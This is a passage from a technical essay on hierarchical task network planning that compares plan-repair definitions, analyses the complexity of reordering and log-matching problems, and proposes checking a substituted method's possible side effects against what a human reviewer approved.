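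| Domain (repair problems) | Outcome | REWRITE | SHOPFixer | IPyHOPPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite (1,000) | solved | 60–85%, depending on the problem | all | all |
| | timeouts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rovers (1,000) | solved | 902 | 973 | 925 |
| | shown to have no repair | 91 | 14 | 18 |
| | timeouts | 7 | 13 | 57 |
| Openstacks (1,500) | solved | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,455 |
| | timeouts | 0 | 0 | 45 |

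The Rovers figures come from the paper's full table. They don't match the paper's discussion section, which gives 99, 35 and 97 failures, the same numbers as the earlier workshop comparison.

REWRITE and SHOPFixer differ in what they count as a repair, and speed can't explain REWRITE's failures. REWRITE never ran out of time on Satellite, and in 91 of its 98 failures on Rovers it ruled out a repair. The problem-by-problem Rovers results imply that SHOPFixer repaired at least 73 of those 91.

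Most of IPyHOPPER's failures in Rovers (57 of 75) were timeouts. Its "no repair" results also need some caution. On the third Rovers problem, it reported that no repair existed in 18 of the 50 cases, but SHOPFixer solved 36 of the same 50, including at least four of those 18. Theorem 5 gives no reason to expect this overlap, so IPyHOPPER presumably misses some repairs that its own definition allows.

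In one Satellite case, REWRITE has to reject the obvious repair. The plan switches on an instrument, turns the satellite to a ground station, calibrates the instrument and turns to the target. Just before the satellite takes the image, the instrument loses its calibration. The obvious repair is to calibrate again, but calibration occurs in the library only as part of a sequence that ends with an observation, so no derivation contains two calibrations without an observation between them. REWRITE correctly reports that no repair exists under its definition. SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER treat the preparation as having failed and repeat it. A person who approved the image would be very unlikely to object to the second calibration.

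In Openstacks, by contrast, REWRITE solved every problem. Zaidins and colleagues had added an action that resets an order, because otherwise many disturbances would have left the factory stuck. They also note that the planner is constrained mostly by the preconditions of actions in that domain, and the methods leave it fairly free. The strictness of the whole-history test therefore depends a lot on how the designer wrote the library. Few designers have written libraries with repair in mind, and the benchmark domains come from planning competitions, where nobody executes the plans.

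REWRITE was also the slowest program overall, but Zaidins and colleagues say to take this result "with a large grain of salt". They found no runnable version of Höller and colleagues' algorithm, so they wrote their own and paired it with SHOP3, the only planner they found that could read and solve the test problems. Höller and colleagues had meant their formulation to be conceptually clean and hadn't yet tuned it for speed. The caveat applies much more to the running times than to the verdicts.

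### Failure recovery outside the refinement space

The disagreement also arises outside these three programs. In belief-desire-intention (BDI), a long-established design for software agents, the agent doesn't plan everything in advance. It picks a recipe for its current task, starts acting, and tries another recipe if the first one fails. In *Addendum to "HTN Acting"*, De Silva (2018) formally defines this behaviour in HTN terms and compares the resulting histories with HTN solutions.

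In his formalism, an agent can decompose a task, execute an action, or replace a method whose next steps can't proceed. A replacement is complete if the agent has carried out none of the old method's steps, and partial if it has carried out some. The new steps inherit the constraints on the old task, so a second attempt at BackUp still has to finish before Upgrade.

De Silva's Theorem 2 shows that, in histories without partial replacements, the action sequences an agent can complete are exactly the HTN solutions. Changing methods before a task has started therefore never takes an agent outside the refinement space. Theorem 3 shows that some successful executions with failure recovery have action sequences that are not HTN solutions.

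His proof uses a Mars rover that must deliver soil data and, if it can, the soil sample. In one method, the rover drives to the lander and delivers both. In the other, used when the battery is low, it sends only the data by radio. The rover starts the first method by calibrating its instruments and pointing its cameras ahead. A separate image-processing task then drains the battery, so the rover can't move. It switches to the second method and completes the task by radio. The history contains both the preparations for driving and the radio transmission, and no HTN solution contains both.

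Theorem 3 shows that an agent can use only permitted methods, finish every task, and still produce a history that its own library can't generate. The theorem proves only that such histories exist, and a partial replacement can stay inside the refinement space if the library has a derivation for the combined sequence.

De Silva's agent keeps a list of untried methods for each task and removes each one it uses, so it could follow the failed copy with an upload but couldn't run (copy, check) again for the same BackUp. By contrast, SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER can repeat a method whenever its preconditions hold. If every copy comes out corrupt, a system that calls either program after each failure can go on copying indefinitely, and each new plan passes the test.

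### Whole history or remaining work

A person's approval of an abstract plan can therefore mean two things. On the whole-history reading, everything the system has done and will do must form one derivation from the approved tasks. On the remaining-work reading, the system may abandon an attempt, and only the work from now on must follow from the unfinished tasks. In their SHOPFixer paper, Goldman and colleagues call the stricter whole-history reading "arguably" more correct, but add that one could equally object to its "counterintuitive limitations".

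For the three-line upgrade, the remaining-work reading seems closer to what people mean. Someone who approves BackUp wants a backup and expects a second attempt if the first fails. It would be tiresome if the system stopped to ask after one corrupt file when another permitted method was available.

For other plans, the steps already carried out matter. A doctor who approves treatment with either of two drugs hasn't approved half a course of one followed by a full course of the other. The two might interact, and perhaps that's why the library contains no method that combines them. Goldman, Zaidins and colleagues make a similar distinction in their workshop comparison. The strict definition suits libraries that capture important facts about which sequences are correct, and the relaxed one suits cases where the exact path matters less.

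That comparison cites the toll example in support of strictness, but a careful restart handles the example correctly. When the driver finds the road closed at G, the failed action belongs to "move G–H". Restarting only that task adds three toll segments with three payments, and the payment for the segment already driven is still pending higher in the tree, so the driver pays four times, as required. That pending payment is lost only if the restart discards the larger task that contains it. In this library the larger task begins at C, which the car has already left, so it can't be restarted. If the tasks named only the destination, the definition would allow the larger restart, although SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER both try the smaller repair first.

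The more serious gap in the remaining-work reading concerns the effects of the abandoned attempt. Suppose the backup succeeds and the system runs stop, but the service ends up neither running nor stopped. Install can't run, so the system restarts Upgrade with the standby server. The history is then copy, check, stop, install-on-standby, switch, email.

SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER both permit this. In the model, though, running is false at the end. The standby method never starts anything, because it is written on the assumption that the service has stayed up, and the restart abandoned the only method that contains start. In reality, the standby server may be serving customers normally while a hung process remains on the main machine, but no step in the plan deals with that process. The whole-history test rejects the sequence because every derivation that contains stop also contains start. It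 also rejects the harmless second calibration for the same formal reason, since it detects that an attempt was left unfinished but does not distinguish harmful cases from harmless ones.

Zaidins and colleagues recognize that unfinished attempts create obligations. In their travel example, an airline cancels a flight after the passenger has checked a bag and ordered a meal. They describe the best repair as one that keeps the existing commitments, such as paying for the meal and leaving the bag with the same airline. The definitions of SHOPFixer's and IPyHOPPER's repairs don't require this. If ordering the meal was part of the task that the system restarts, the new plan can omit paying for it. The travel-agent tests in *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* don't show how often this happens, because they don't assume that the traveller has already carried out part of the trip.

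One way to avoid leftovers is to assume they can be reversed. *HOTRiDE* (Ayan, Kuter and colleagues, 2007), a forerunner of SHOPFixer, mentions an earlier planner that relied on being able to restore some facts to their initial values after a failure. *HOTRiDE* does not make this assumption, because it doesn't hold in some real domains. For example, a planner can easily delete a corrupt file but can't unsend an email.

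A restart high in the tree repeats finished tasks along with the failed one, so it can send the announcement twice, as replanning can. Ayan and colleagues ran into this problem and could not see how to tell a redundant repetition from a necessary one. They suggested adding methods that check whether a subtask's effects already hold and, if so, decompose it into no steps. The Satellite domain has such methods, called "already-on" and "no-calibration-needed". For the upgrade, the designer could let Announce decompose into no steps when announced is true.

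In an evacuation-planning test, Ayan and colleagues gave the planner SHOP similar bookkeeping methods and let it replan from scratch. SHOP then reached its goals about as often as HOTRiDE did. HOTRiDE always used the optimal 12 actions, while SHOP generally used more, partly because it repeated work it had already done. Ayan and colleagues acknowledge that writing the extra methods puts the whole burden on the domain designer.

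The whole-history reading also misses some failures, because it matches the names of actions and not their results. Suppose check runs but fails to establish backed-up, perhaps because the disk breaks at that moment. The executed prefix is now copy, check, which is a complete BackUp according to the tree. No later action has backed-up as a precondition, so the system can carry on with stop, install, start, email. The history is derivable, and the upgrade goes ahead without a backup. SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER don't detect the problem either, because they find no broken preconditions in the remaining steps. Making backed-up a precondition of install and of switch would fix this under all three definitions.

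Pantůčková and Barták (2025), in *Hierarchical Plan Repair via Plan Recognition and Plan Correction*, also describe repair as changing the unexecuted part of a plan while respecting the task hierarchy. Anyone who wants both retries and a history that respects the hierarchy can write the retries into the library. A method that decomposes BackUp into (copy, export, encrypt, upload) makes the history of the corrupt backup derivable, and one that decomposes it into (copy, copy, check) allows exactly one repeated copy. The designer then decides how many attempts the approval covers. A recursive method, (copy, BackUp), covers any number of failed copies, but unless the designer adds a condition, it also allows a plan with fifty copies when nothing has gone wrong. In either case, someone has to foresee the failure and add the method before the person approves the plan.

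A system can apply different readings to different tasks. An interrupted copy leaves a useless file on a disk, but an interrupted in-place upgrade can leave the service down. The designer could therefore mark BackUp as safe to restart and require Upgrade to finish, or explicitly undo, whatever it has begun. The designer would then need to know what each method leaves behind at every point where it might stop. That information belongs in the task's side-effect profile, but the methods in an ordinary HTN library don't supply it.

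## Reordering steps

Unlike a retry, which adds actions to a plan, a reordering changes only when the existing actions run. It can still defeat the purpose of one of them. Sending the email first does no harm to the approved six-action plan, but moving the backup after the installation makes the backup nearly useless.

"Reordering" covers several different changes, which we can distinguish by counting linearisations. The network that uses copy, check, stop, install and start has six linearisations, one for each position the email can take.

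- Choosing another linearisation: the system sends the email first instead of last. The constraints stay the same, and both sequences were among the six from the start.
- Adding a constraint: the system decides that email must follow start. Only one linearisation remains.
- Removing a constraint: the system drops the rule that the backup precedes the upgrade. The number of linearisations rises from 6 to 60, and some of the new ones install the new version before copying anything.

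### Adding and removing constraints

In Geier and Bercher's original definition, a solution has exactly the constraints that its decomposition gives it. The network that requires email after start would not be a solution, because no method imposes that order. Behnke and colleagues relax this definition. Suppose a user asks for a before b when both orders work, and the planner refuses because the hierarchy doesn't require that order. They consider such a refusal "extremely confusing" for the user.

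Their condition is ≺_D ⊆ ≺′, where ≺_D contains the ordering constraints from the derivation and ≺′ contains those of the finished plan. The old derivation still satisfies this condition after a repair that adds a constraint, or one that removes a constraint the planner had added, such as email after start. If the removed constraint came from a method or from the approved plan, the system needs a new derivation that yields the same actions without it.

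No such derivation exists for the backup, because the approved network includes the ordering constraint BackUp ≺ Upgrade and every derivation from that network keeps it.

### One working order or all of them

An added constraint can still spoil a plan by ruling out every order that runs. How serious this is depends on what "executable" means.

Suppose the designer had written the in-place method for Upgrade more loosely: stop comes first, then install and start in either order. The planner returns the chain stop, install, start, and the system later removes the constraint between install and start. The loose method permits that. Two linearisations remain:

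- stop, install, start runs.
- stop, start, install fails, because start makes stopped false and install needs it.

Standard HTN planning counts this network as executable because one linearisation works. Other formalisms require every linearisation to work, so the same reordering fails under them. *More than a Name?* (Bercher, Höller and colleagues, 2016) calls the HTN criterion impractical because people usually want a sequence they can execute, and finding one inside a "solution" network can still be a hard search problem. The paper requires every linearisation to be executable and counts each as a solution in its own right.

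Which guarantee an approved plan needs depends on who picks the final order. If the planner produces one fixed sequence, checking that sequence is enough. If a scheduler or several workers choose the order as they go, the person needs the stricter guarantee, because any of them could start the service before the installation.

A checker can test the stricter property without listing every linearisation. Ten unordered steps have more than 3.6 million. *POP ≡ POCL, Right?* (Bercher and Olz, 2020) restates a test by the planning researcher David Chapman. For every precondition, some earlier step or the initial state must make the fact true. If another step could delete the fact before it is needed, a further step must restore it in between. The loose upgrade fails this test because the stop step makes "stopped" true, the start step may delete it before the install step, and nothing restores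 it. The test runs in time polynomial in the size of the plan.

### ORDER and REORDER

Behnke and colleagues define two problems for a person who wants step t₁ before step t₂. In ORDER, the system adds that constraint to the current plan and changes nothing else, and the problem is to decide whether the result is still a solution. For the loose upgrade, it is still a solution after adding "install before start", but not after adding "start before install".

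They prove that ORDER is NP-complete under the one-linearisation criterion. A computer can quickly confirm a yes answer if someone supplies a working linearisation, but nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm that always finds the answer. The proof takes an arbitrary network N and disguises the question "does N have any executable linearisation?", which is itself NP-complete, as a question about ORDER:

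1. For every action in N, add a helper that has no preconditions and makes that action's preconditions true.
2. Add an action called end, which must follow all of N's actions, and an action called begin, which must precede all the helpers.
3. The enlarged network can run, with begin first and each helper directly before the action it helps. It is therefore a legitimate current plan.
4. Ask for end before begin. Every helper now comes after all of N's actions, too late to help, so the plan still works exactly when N could run by itself.

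Behnke and colleagues attribute this result to a peculiarity of the HTN criterion. If all linearisations had to run, ORDER would be easy, since a polynomial test exists. The system wouldn't even need that test, because a new constraint only removes linearisations, and if all the old ones ran, the remaining ones would too. It would only have to check that the plan doesn't already put t₂ before t₁.

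In REORDER, the system may change any of the constraints but must keep the same actions. The problem is to decide whether some order that puts t₁ before t₂ is a solution. This is NP-complete for a different reason, because the new order may need a new derivation. The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a library can derive a set of actions N from its initial task, which is NP-complete even when no action has preconditions. It then adds a new action a and a new top-level task with two methods. One method puts a before all of N's actions, and the other puts the library's initial task before a.

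The current plan comes from the method that puts a first, and the person asks for one of N's actions to come before a. Only the other method permits that order, and it yields the right actions only if the library can derive N. Nothing in this construction has preconditions, so every order can be executed, and requiring all linearisations to be executable would not make REORDER any easier.

These are worst-case results, and a computer can try all 720 orders of a six-action plan. They matter more for plans with dozens of loosely ordered steps. Behnke and colleagues also recommend changing as few constraints as possible, so that the user can follow what happened, and warning the user if a larger change is necessary.

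### Matching a log to a plan

Suppose the system has finished and left a log of action names, and someone wants to know whether the log is a linearisation of the network the planner produced. This is easy to check if every name occurs once, but Lin and Bercher (2023) prove in *Was Fixing This Really That Hard?* that the problem is NP-complete in general.

The difficulty comes from repeated names. If the plan contains both BackUp and the task Archive, whose only method is (copy), a log might read copy, check, copy. By name alone, either copy could belong to either task, and only the constraints can determine which. If twenty names each occur twice, there are more than a million ways to match the log to the plan.

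Lin and Bercher's proof encodes 3SAT, a logic puzzle, in such choices. The goal of the puzzle is to find truth values that satisfy every clause in a list. Each clause offers three alternatives, such as "x is true or y is false or z is true".

- Each variable becomes two tasks with the same action name, one for "true" and one for "false".
- Each clause becomes three tasks that share another name. Each represents one alternative and must follow the matching variable task.
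- The log runs every variable's action once, then every clause's action once, then all the leftovers.

Matching the first group of actions to tasks amounts to choosing truth values. A clause's action can come next only if the chosen values include one of its alternatives. So the log fits the plan exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

A system can avoid this search by logging the task identifier next to each action name. The checker then only has to compare positions in the log with the plan's constraints. Lin and Bercher find a similar drop in difficulty for the problem of correcting a faulty library by deleting actions or constraints from its methods. This problem is NP-complete even when the decomposition trees are supplied, but it is solvable in polynomial time once the designer also supplies the matching between tasks and logged actions.

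Identifiers matter even if the person approved every individual action. *More than a Name?* stated that checking a plan is easy when there are no abstract tasks and all linearisations must run. Bercher, Lin and Alford (2022) correct this in *Tight Bounds for Hybrid Planning*, because the earlier proof covered whether the plan could run but not whether it refined the initial plan. If a repair gives the steps new identifiers, checking refinement is NP-complete too, so the repair should keep the original identifiers.

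### Interleaved tasks

The approved network has no constraint between Upgrade and Announce, so their steps may interleave. The approval therefore covers the sequence copy, check, stop, email, install, start. In that order, customers read about the new version while the service is down and the old version is still on the disk.

The approved plan allows 24 sequences. The email goes out while the service is stopped in four of them, before the new version is in place in 18, and as the last step in only four. A reviewer who reads the three task names from top to bottom probably imagines one of the four that end with the email, and may not have pictured the others.

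The reviewer might instead have understood "any time" to mean before or after the upgrade, with each task running as a unit. Ordering constraints can't express that, because adding Upgrade ≺ Announce keeps their steps from mixing but also fixes which task goes first. Bäckström (1998), in *Computational Aspects of Reordering Plans*, notes a similar limit in his formalism, which can forbid two actions from running in parallel but can't forbid two sets of actions from overlapping.

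A block is a group of steps that no outside step may interrupt, although the block as a whole can move. Suppose the plan also contained Restart, with the method (stop, start), in no fixed order relative to the in-place upgrade. Their five actions can be interleaved in ten ways, but only the two that finish one task before starting the other will run. The one-linearisation criterion accepts the unordered plan, but someone must still find those two orders. The all-linearisations criterion rejects the plan because the other eight orders fail. If both tasks are blocks, the plan allows exactly the two orders that work.

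In *Execution Flexibility in Automated Planning*, Islam, Noor and colleagues (2026) compared ways of relaxing the order of steps in finished plans, using 3,345 plans from 46 competition domains. Methods that use blocks left substantially more pairs of steps unordered than methods designed to find the smallest possible set of constraints. The latter search for a minimum among ordinary partial orders, while blocks change which constraints are necessary. Islam and colleagues used blocks to increase flexibility, but a reviewer could also use them to prevent an email from being sent in the middle of an upgrade.

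### Causal links

Sometimes the reviewer cares about the order of steps only because it secures a condition. Causal links, which SHOPFixer uses to find broken steps, can also protect such a condition. A link connects the step that makes the condition true (the producer) to the step that needs it (the consumer), and no step between them may make it false. If a step could, the planner must move it before the producer or after the consumer.

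Suppose install has backed-up as a precondition, and another task includes an action called purge that deletes old files, including the backup. The constraint check ≺ install allows the order check, purge, install. That sequence can't run as it stands, but a system could fix it by taking a second backup after the purge, if the library allows one. The precondition would then hold when install begins, but there would be no backup between the purge and the second backup. A causal link from the first check to install forbids the purge anywhere between those two steps.

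In the formalism of Bercher, Lin and Alford, links can also connect abstract tasks. A link for backed-up could run from BackUp to Upgrade, and each method would specify which of its steps inherits the link. After decomposition, the link would run from check or upload to install or switch. *More than a Name?* does not let decomposition discard such a link, because that would cancel a commitment made at the abstract level. A person could therefore approve the link before anyone has chosen the methods.

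A reordered plan can satisfy a link but violate an ordering constraint. The sequence stop, copy, check, install, start, email satisfies the link because the backup exists before the installation. It violates BackUp ≺ Upgrade because stop belongs to Upgrade and comes before copy. Backing up a stopped service may be safer, since nothing changes during the copying, but it lengthens the outage. A reviewer who only wanted a backup before the installation would accept this reordering, but one who wanted the service up as long as possible would not.

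Links can also be too strict. Bercher and Olz reproduce an example with four steps in which all six permitted orders work, but no set of causal links covers all six. An equivalent case has two servers and one inventory. Each server's task is to patch the server, which makes the inventory out of date, and then refresh the inventory. In every permitted order, the last step is a refresh, so the inventory ends up current. But a causal link must have one particular refresh as its source, and the other server's patch might come after that refresh. Protecting the link requires an extra constraint, which excludes one of the six orders even though it works.

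### Orderings the reviewer relied on

A planner usually prints a plan as a numbered list, which puts every pair of steps in order, though for many pairs the order doesn't matter. Bäckström observes that when two actions conflict, a planner has to order them but often can't determine which order is better, so it picks one arbitrarily. In his example, a factory assembles toy cars, and the chassis can be at only one workstation at a time, so the top and the wheels must be mounted one after the other, in either order. One plan takes 29 time units when its steps run in sequence, 25 when the factory removes unnecessary ordering constraints and runs steps in parallel, and 16 when it can also reverse the two mounting steps.

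*User-Centered Planning* points out that some linearisations of a plan can confuse people even when all of them are valid, so a system may also choose the printed order because it reads well. The reviewer can't tell from the list whether the email needs to come last.

Software can recover some of the reasons. Islam and colleagues describe a method called explanation-based order generalisation, which labels each constraint with its cause and removes those without one. In the upgrade, copy precedes check because check needs the fact copied, and install precedes start because start would delete a fact that install needs. Nothing in the table of actions explains why check precedes stop, so the method would delete the approved constraint between backup and upgrade, along with the accidental one between start and email. A constraint without a causal label may still have a reason that the model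 doesn't contain.

Causal analysis can also leave open which ordering constraint to keep. If install needs backed-up and the plan makes both a local backup and an uploaded one, either backup could come after the installation, but not both. The software can keep either constraint, but only the reviewer knows whether the local copy was the one that mattered.

To judge a later reordering, the system therefore has to store more than the printed list at approval. It needs the partial order with its identifiers, the decomposition tree, and the source of every constraint. For the printed plan copy, check, stop, install, start, email, the record would include entries like these:

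| Order in the printed plan | Source | Causal reason | What a repair may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| copy before check | method for BackUp | check needs copied | keep it, unless another derivation allows the change |
| check before stop | approved plan | none in the model | keep it |
| install before start | method for Upgrade | start makes stopped false | keep it, unless another derivation allows the change |
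| start before email | planner's choice | none | change it, unless the reviewer relied on it |

The last entry requires asking the reviewer, because neither the library nor the tree contains the answer. If the email must wait until the upgrade has finished, the approved plan should include Upgrade ≺ Announce, which leaves four of the 24 sequences. If it must wait only until the new version is installed, a causal link for upgraded leaves six. In the two extra sequences, the email goes out after install but before start, while the service is still down.

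Asking about every pair would be tedious. *Some Orders Are Important* (Katz, Lee and colleagues, 2024) lets a person mark actions whose relative order matters. It treats two plans as equivalent if they contain the same actions and put the marked ones in the same order. The paper's reasons for not ignoring order altogether include preconditions and preferences missing from the model, which are the two gaps in the upgrade example. If the reviewer marks install and email, the six orders of the printed plan fall into two groups, those with the email before the installation and those with it after.

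Katz and colleagues tested this on 1,555 planning tasks, choosing the marked actions themselves. In one task, about four million optimal plans reduced to eight that differed in a way that mattered. The scheme is somewhat coarse because it makes the order of every pair of marked actions significant. If check were also marked, to protect the backup, then whether the email goes out before or after check would count as a significant difference, though probably nobody cares about it. Recording individual pairs avoids this but requires the reviewer to answer more questions.

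## Effects and side effects of a substituted method

When the disk is full, the upload passes the derivation test and keeps every ordering constraint, although it sends customer records to another company. It passes the test because any method listed under BackUp in the library counts as a way of doing BackUp.

No test can detect a difference that the model leaves out, so the upgrade model needs a few more facts. Space-used means that a backup takes up room on the local disk. Plaintext means that an unencrypted file of customer records sits on a shared drive, and offsite means that another company holds a copy of the records. A fourth fact, records, is true throughout and means that there is something to back up. Four actions change:

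| Action | Extra precondition | Also makes true | Also makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| copy | records | space-used | |
| export | records | plaintext | |
| encrypt | | | plaintext |
| upload | | offsite | |

### Stated effects and legality criteria

Some formalisms let the designer give an abstract task preconditions and effects of its own. BackUp could require records and promise backed-up, and someone could then check each method against that declaration. In *More than a Name?*, Bercher and colleagues survey the conditions that planning researchers have proposed for this check, which they call legality criteria. They restate four of them in a common formalism:

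- Downward compatibility is the weakest. Some step of the method must need each stated precondition, with no causal link inside the method already supplying it, and some step must produce each stated effect.
- Biundo and Schattenberg's criterion adds that the method's first steps must need the stated preconditions. Whenever all the method's orders can run from a state that satisfies those preconditions, the stated effects must hold at the end. At least one such starting state must exist.
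- Yang's criterion forbids any step from undoing a stated effect after the step that produces it. No step may supply a stated precondition before the step that needs it. If one step could delete a fact that another needs, a further step must restore it in between.
- Young, Pollack and Moore's criterion requires downward compatibility and a chain of causal links between preconditions and effects, so that the stated preconditions contribute to the result.

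The upload method meets all four. Export needs records, upload produces backed-up, and the three steps can run from any state that contains records. No step deletes anything that matters to another, and causal links lead from export through encrypt to upload. Small changes to the method show what each criterion rejects:

| Method for BackUp | Downward compatible | Biundo and Schattenberg | Yang | Young and colleagues |
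|---|---|---|---|---|
| export, encrypt, upload | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| export, encrypt, upload, purge | yes | no | no | yes |
| export, mark | yes | yes | yes | no |
| export, encrypt (network off), upload (network on) | yes | no | yes | yes |
| export, encrypt, upload, publish | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Purge deletes the backup that upload just made. Mark sets backed-up to true without any link to the exported records. In the fourth method, encrypt can run only with the network off and upload only with it on. No single starting state allows both, but Yang's criterion accepts the method because another task could switch the network on between the two steps.

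Publish puts the customer records on a public website. The method still meets all four criteria because it delivers a backup and publishing doesn't interfere with that. Legality criteria require a method to achieve the task's stated effects but don't limit what else it does.

Extra effects one level further down can even undo an abstract task's stated effect. Suppose a method for BackUp ends with another abstract task, Tidy, whose only stated effect is a tidy disk, and one method for Tidy includes purge, which deletes the backup. Tidy's method is legal because deleting the backup is merely an extra effect. BackUp's method is also legal because the check uses only Tidy's stated effects, so a plan that uses both methods ends without a backup. Bercher and colleagues point out this weakness in Biundo and Schattenberg's criterion, which is otherwise among the stronger ones.

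They also prove that any ordinary HTN problem can be rewritten to satisfy all four criteria without changing its solutions. The rewriting wraps each action in its own abstract task and states no preconditions or effects for any abstract task. A library can therefore satisfy the criteria just because its designer declared none.

Russell and Norvig's textbook contains a stricter rule, under which an abstract task must list every precondition of its steps that the steps don't achieve themselves. Copy needs disk-free, so BackUp would have to require it too. BackUp would then be unavailable whenever the disk was full, which is when the system needs the upload method. Bercher and colleagues leave this rule out of their analysis because it conflicts with downward compatibility when a task has several methods.

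### Guaranteed and possible effects

A program can compute a task's effects from its refinements instead of relying on declared effects. *Revealing Hidden Preconditions and Effects of Compound HTN Planning Tasks* (Olz, Biundo and Bercher, 2021) defines these effects for libraries whose tasks have a fixed order. Let E(c) be the set of states from which at least one refinement of task c can run, and let R_s(c) be the set of states in which such a refinement can end if it starts in s.

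- A fact is a guaranteed positive effect of c if it is true in every state of R_s(c), for every s in E(c), and was not already true in every s in E(c).
- It is a possible positive effect if, for some s in E(c), it is false in s and true in some state of R_s(c).
- It is a possible negative effect if, for some s in E(c), it is true in s and false in some state of R_s(c).

The definitions also work for a single method, if we treat the method as the only one for a new abstract task. For the backup, the positive effects are:

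| | Guaranteed | Possible |
|---|---|---|
| BackUp | backed-up | backed-up, copied, space-used, exported, encrypted, offsite |
| copy, check | backed-up, copied, space-used | the same |
| export, encrypt, upload | backed-up, exported, encrypted, offsite | the same |

This catches the hidden purge, since backed-up is no longer a guaranteed effect of BackUp if some refinement deletes it at the end.

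Olz and colleagues also define the effects of a task from a particular state, which suits repair because the current state is usually known. When the disk has room, offsite is a possible effect of BackUp, but it becomes guaranteed when the disk is full, because only the upload can run. The task the person approved still has the same name and methods, but it can no longer finish without sending the records away.

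A planner can find these effects by solving planning problems. To decide whether offsite is a possible effect of BackUp, the planner starts from a state in which every fact except offsite is true and searches for a refinement of BackUp that ends with offsite true. The extra true facts can't block any action, because actions in this formalism can only require facts to be true. The planner finds the sequence export, encrypt, upload, so offsite is possible. To decide whether offsite is guaranteed, the planner searches for a refinement that ends with offsite false. It finds the sequence copy, check, so offsite isn't guaranteed.

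Each such question is as hard as planning itself. Olz and colleagues prove that it is PSPACE-complete for libraries without recursion and for some restricted kinds of recursion, and EXPTIME-complete in general. Every known method therefore takes exponential time in the worst case, and for unrestricted libraries no method can avoid this.

They therefore propose a relaxation that ignores the preconditions of actions and runs in polynomial time. It examines one fact at a time and deletes every action that doesn't affect that fact. The outcome then depends on which remaining action can come last. For offsite, the upload method is reduced to the single action upload and the local method has no actions left, so the effect is possible but not guaranteed. For plaintext, the upload method is reduced to export followed by encrypt. Encrypt comes last, so plaintext is false at the end.

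An analysis that ignores preconditions includes refinements that could never run. Suppose the library had a method that disconnects the network and then tries to upload. The exact analysis would discard this method, while the relaxed one would list offsite as one of its possible effects. The relaxed analysis can therefore list effects that could never occur, but it never omits one that could, which is the safer error for a reviewer who wants to know what could go wrong.

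The number of false alarms depends on the domain. Olz, Lodemann and colleagues (2025) ran both analyses on domains from the planning competitions in *An Extensive Empirical Evaluation of Inferring Preconditions and Effects of Compound Tasks*. The exact analysis was so slow that they limited it to the smallest problem in nearly every domain, and it still exceeded the 15-day limit in two domains. Where they could compare the results, the relaxed analysis listed 2,784 possible positive effects of abstract tasks, of which 2,182 were real. For negative effects, 4,040 of 4,083 were real. About a fifth of the warnings about new facts were therefore false, which a reviewer could perhaps tolerate. The relaxed analysis finished within half an hour on 887 of 953 problems.

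A list of possible effects doesn't show which of them can occur together. Space-used and offsite are both on BackUp's list, but no single refinement produces both. Suppose another method could store the decryption key with a company that might also hold the encrypted records. A person could accept the company holding either the key or the records, but not both. Olz and Bercher (2023), in *Can They Come Together?*, study whether a given group of effects can occur together, ignoring preconditions. For groups of a fixed size, such as pairs, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. For groups of any size it is NP-complete, and the proof again encodes 3SAT, this time in the planner's choice of methods.

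### Who chooses the refinement

Planners already reason about abstract tasks before they choose methods. In Marthi, Russell and Wolfe's angelic semantics, the meaning of an abstract task is the set of states that its refinements can reach. An abstract plan is a solution if at least one reachable state satisfies the goal, because the planner chooses the refinement and can pick one that leads to that state.

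These sets are hard to compute, so a planner works with approximations. Olz and colleagues describe two kinds. A sound description contains only reachable states but may miss some, so if it includes a goal state, the abstract plan will work. A complete description contains every reachable state and perhaps some others, so if it includes no goal state, the planner can drop the plan without looking at its details.

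This optimism is justified for a search algorithm, but it can mislead a reviewer about costs. *Admissible Abstractions for Near-optimal Task and Motion Planning* (Vega-Brown and Roy, 2018) applies angelic semantics to robot movement and gives each abstract step a lower and an upper bound on its cost. The upper bound guarantees only that some detailed plan costs no more than the bound. Suppose the local copy costs $1 and the upload costs $50. While the disk has room, $1 is a correct upper bound for BackUp in this sense, but the person who approved BackUp may still get a bill for $50.

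The opposite, "demonic" convention assumes that whoever makes the choice will make the worst one. The newsletter *Computer Things* explains that people who prove programs correct prefer it because they are "paranoid to a fault". BackUp can keep the records in the building under the angelic reading, because the sequence copy, check keeps them there, but it can't be relied on to do so under the demonic reading, because the system might upload them.

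A reviewer's situation is closer to the demonic one, even if the system isn't designed to cause harm. The system picks the refinement by its own criteria, such as speed or the number of steps. If those criteria don't include where the records go, the reviewer has no reason to expect a favourable choice. The angelic reading is still appropriate for deciding whether the task can succeed at all, because the system's goal is to make the backup the reviewer wants.

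Checking the worst case can be too pessimistic at approval, when all the methods are still open. One bad method for BackUp would make the whole task unacceptable, although the system might never use that method. This is much less of a problem at repair time, because the system has proposed a particular substitute and the check needs to consider only the choices that the substitute leaves open. If the substitute is already a full sequence of actions starting from a known state, a simulation gives its modelled effects directly.

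### The side-effect profile test

This suggests a criterion that a computer can apply: the possible effects of the substitute must lie within the side-effect profile that the person accepted at approval. To state it precisely, let W be the set of facts that the person wants watched. Within W, let A⁺ contain the facts that may become true and A⁻ the facts that may become false. A method m passes if

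poss⁺(m) ∩ W ⊆ A⁺ and poss⁻(m) ∩ W ⊆ A⁻,

where poss⁺(m) and poss⁻(m) are its possible positive and negative effects. The watched set keeps out bookkeeping facts such as copied and exported, which would otherwise make almost every substitution fail.

For the backup, W can contain space-used, plaintext and offsite. Nobody minds if any of these becomes false, so A⁻ contains all three. The two methods affect them as follows:

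| Watched fact | copy, check | export, encrypt, upload | Can the operator reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| space-used | true at the end | no change | yes, by deleting the file |
| plaintext | no change | true until encrypt runs | the file yes, but not what someone has read |
| offsite | no change | true at the end | no, the other company controls the copy |

If a person accepts only the use of local storage, then A⁺ = {space-used}, so the local copy passes and the upload fails. If the disk is full, the system has to stop and ask, even though a valid refinement exists. Another person might also accept encrypted records on an outside server and set A⁺ = {space-used, offsite}, in which case both methods pass.

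The second person may still have missed that, between export and encrypt, the unencrypted records sit on a shared drive where colleagues could read them. The test doesn't detect this because it compares only the states before and after the method, and plaintext is false in both. The only trace of the exposure is that plaintext appears among the method's possible negative effects, which wrongly suggests that the upload removes plaintext files that already existed.

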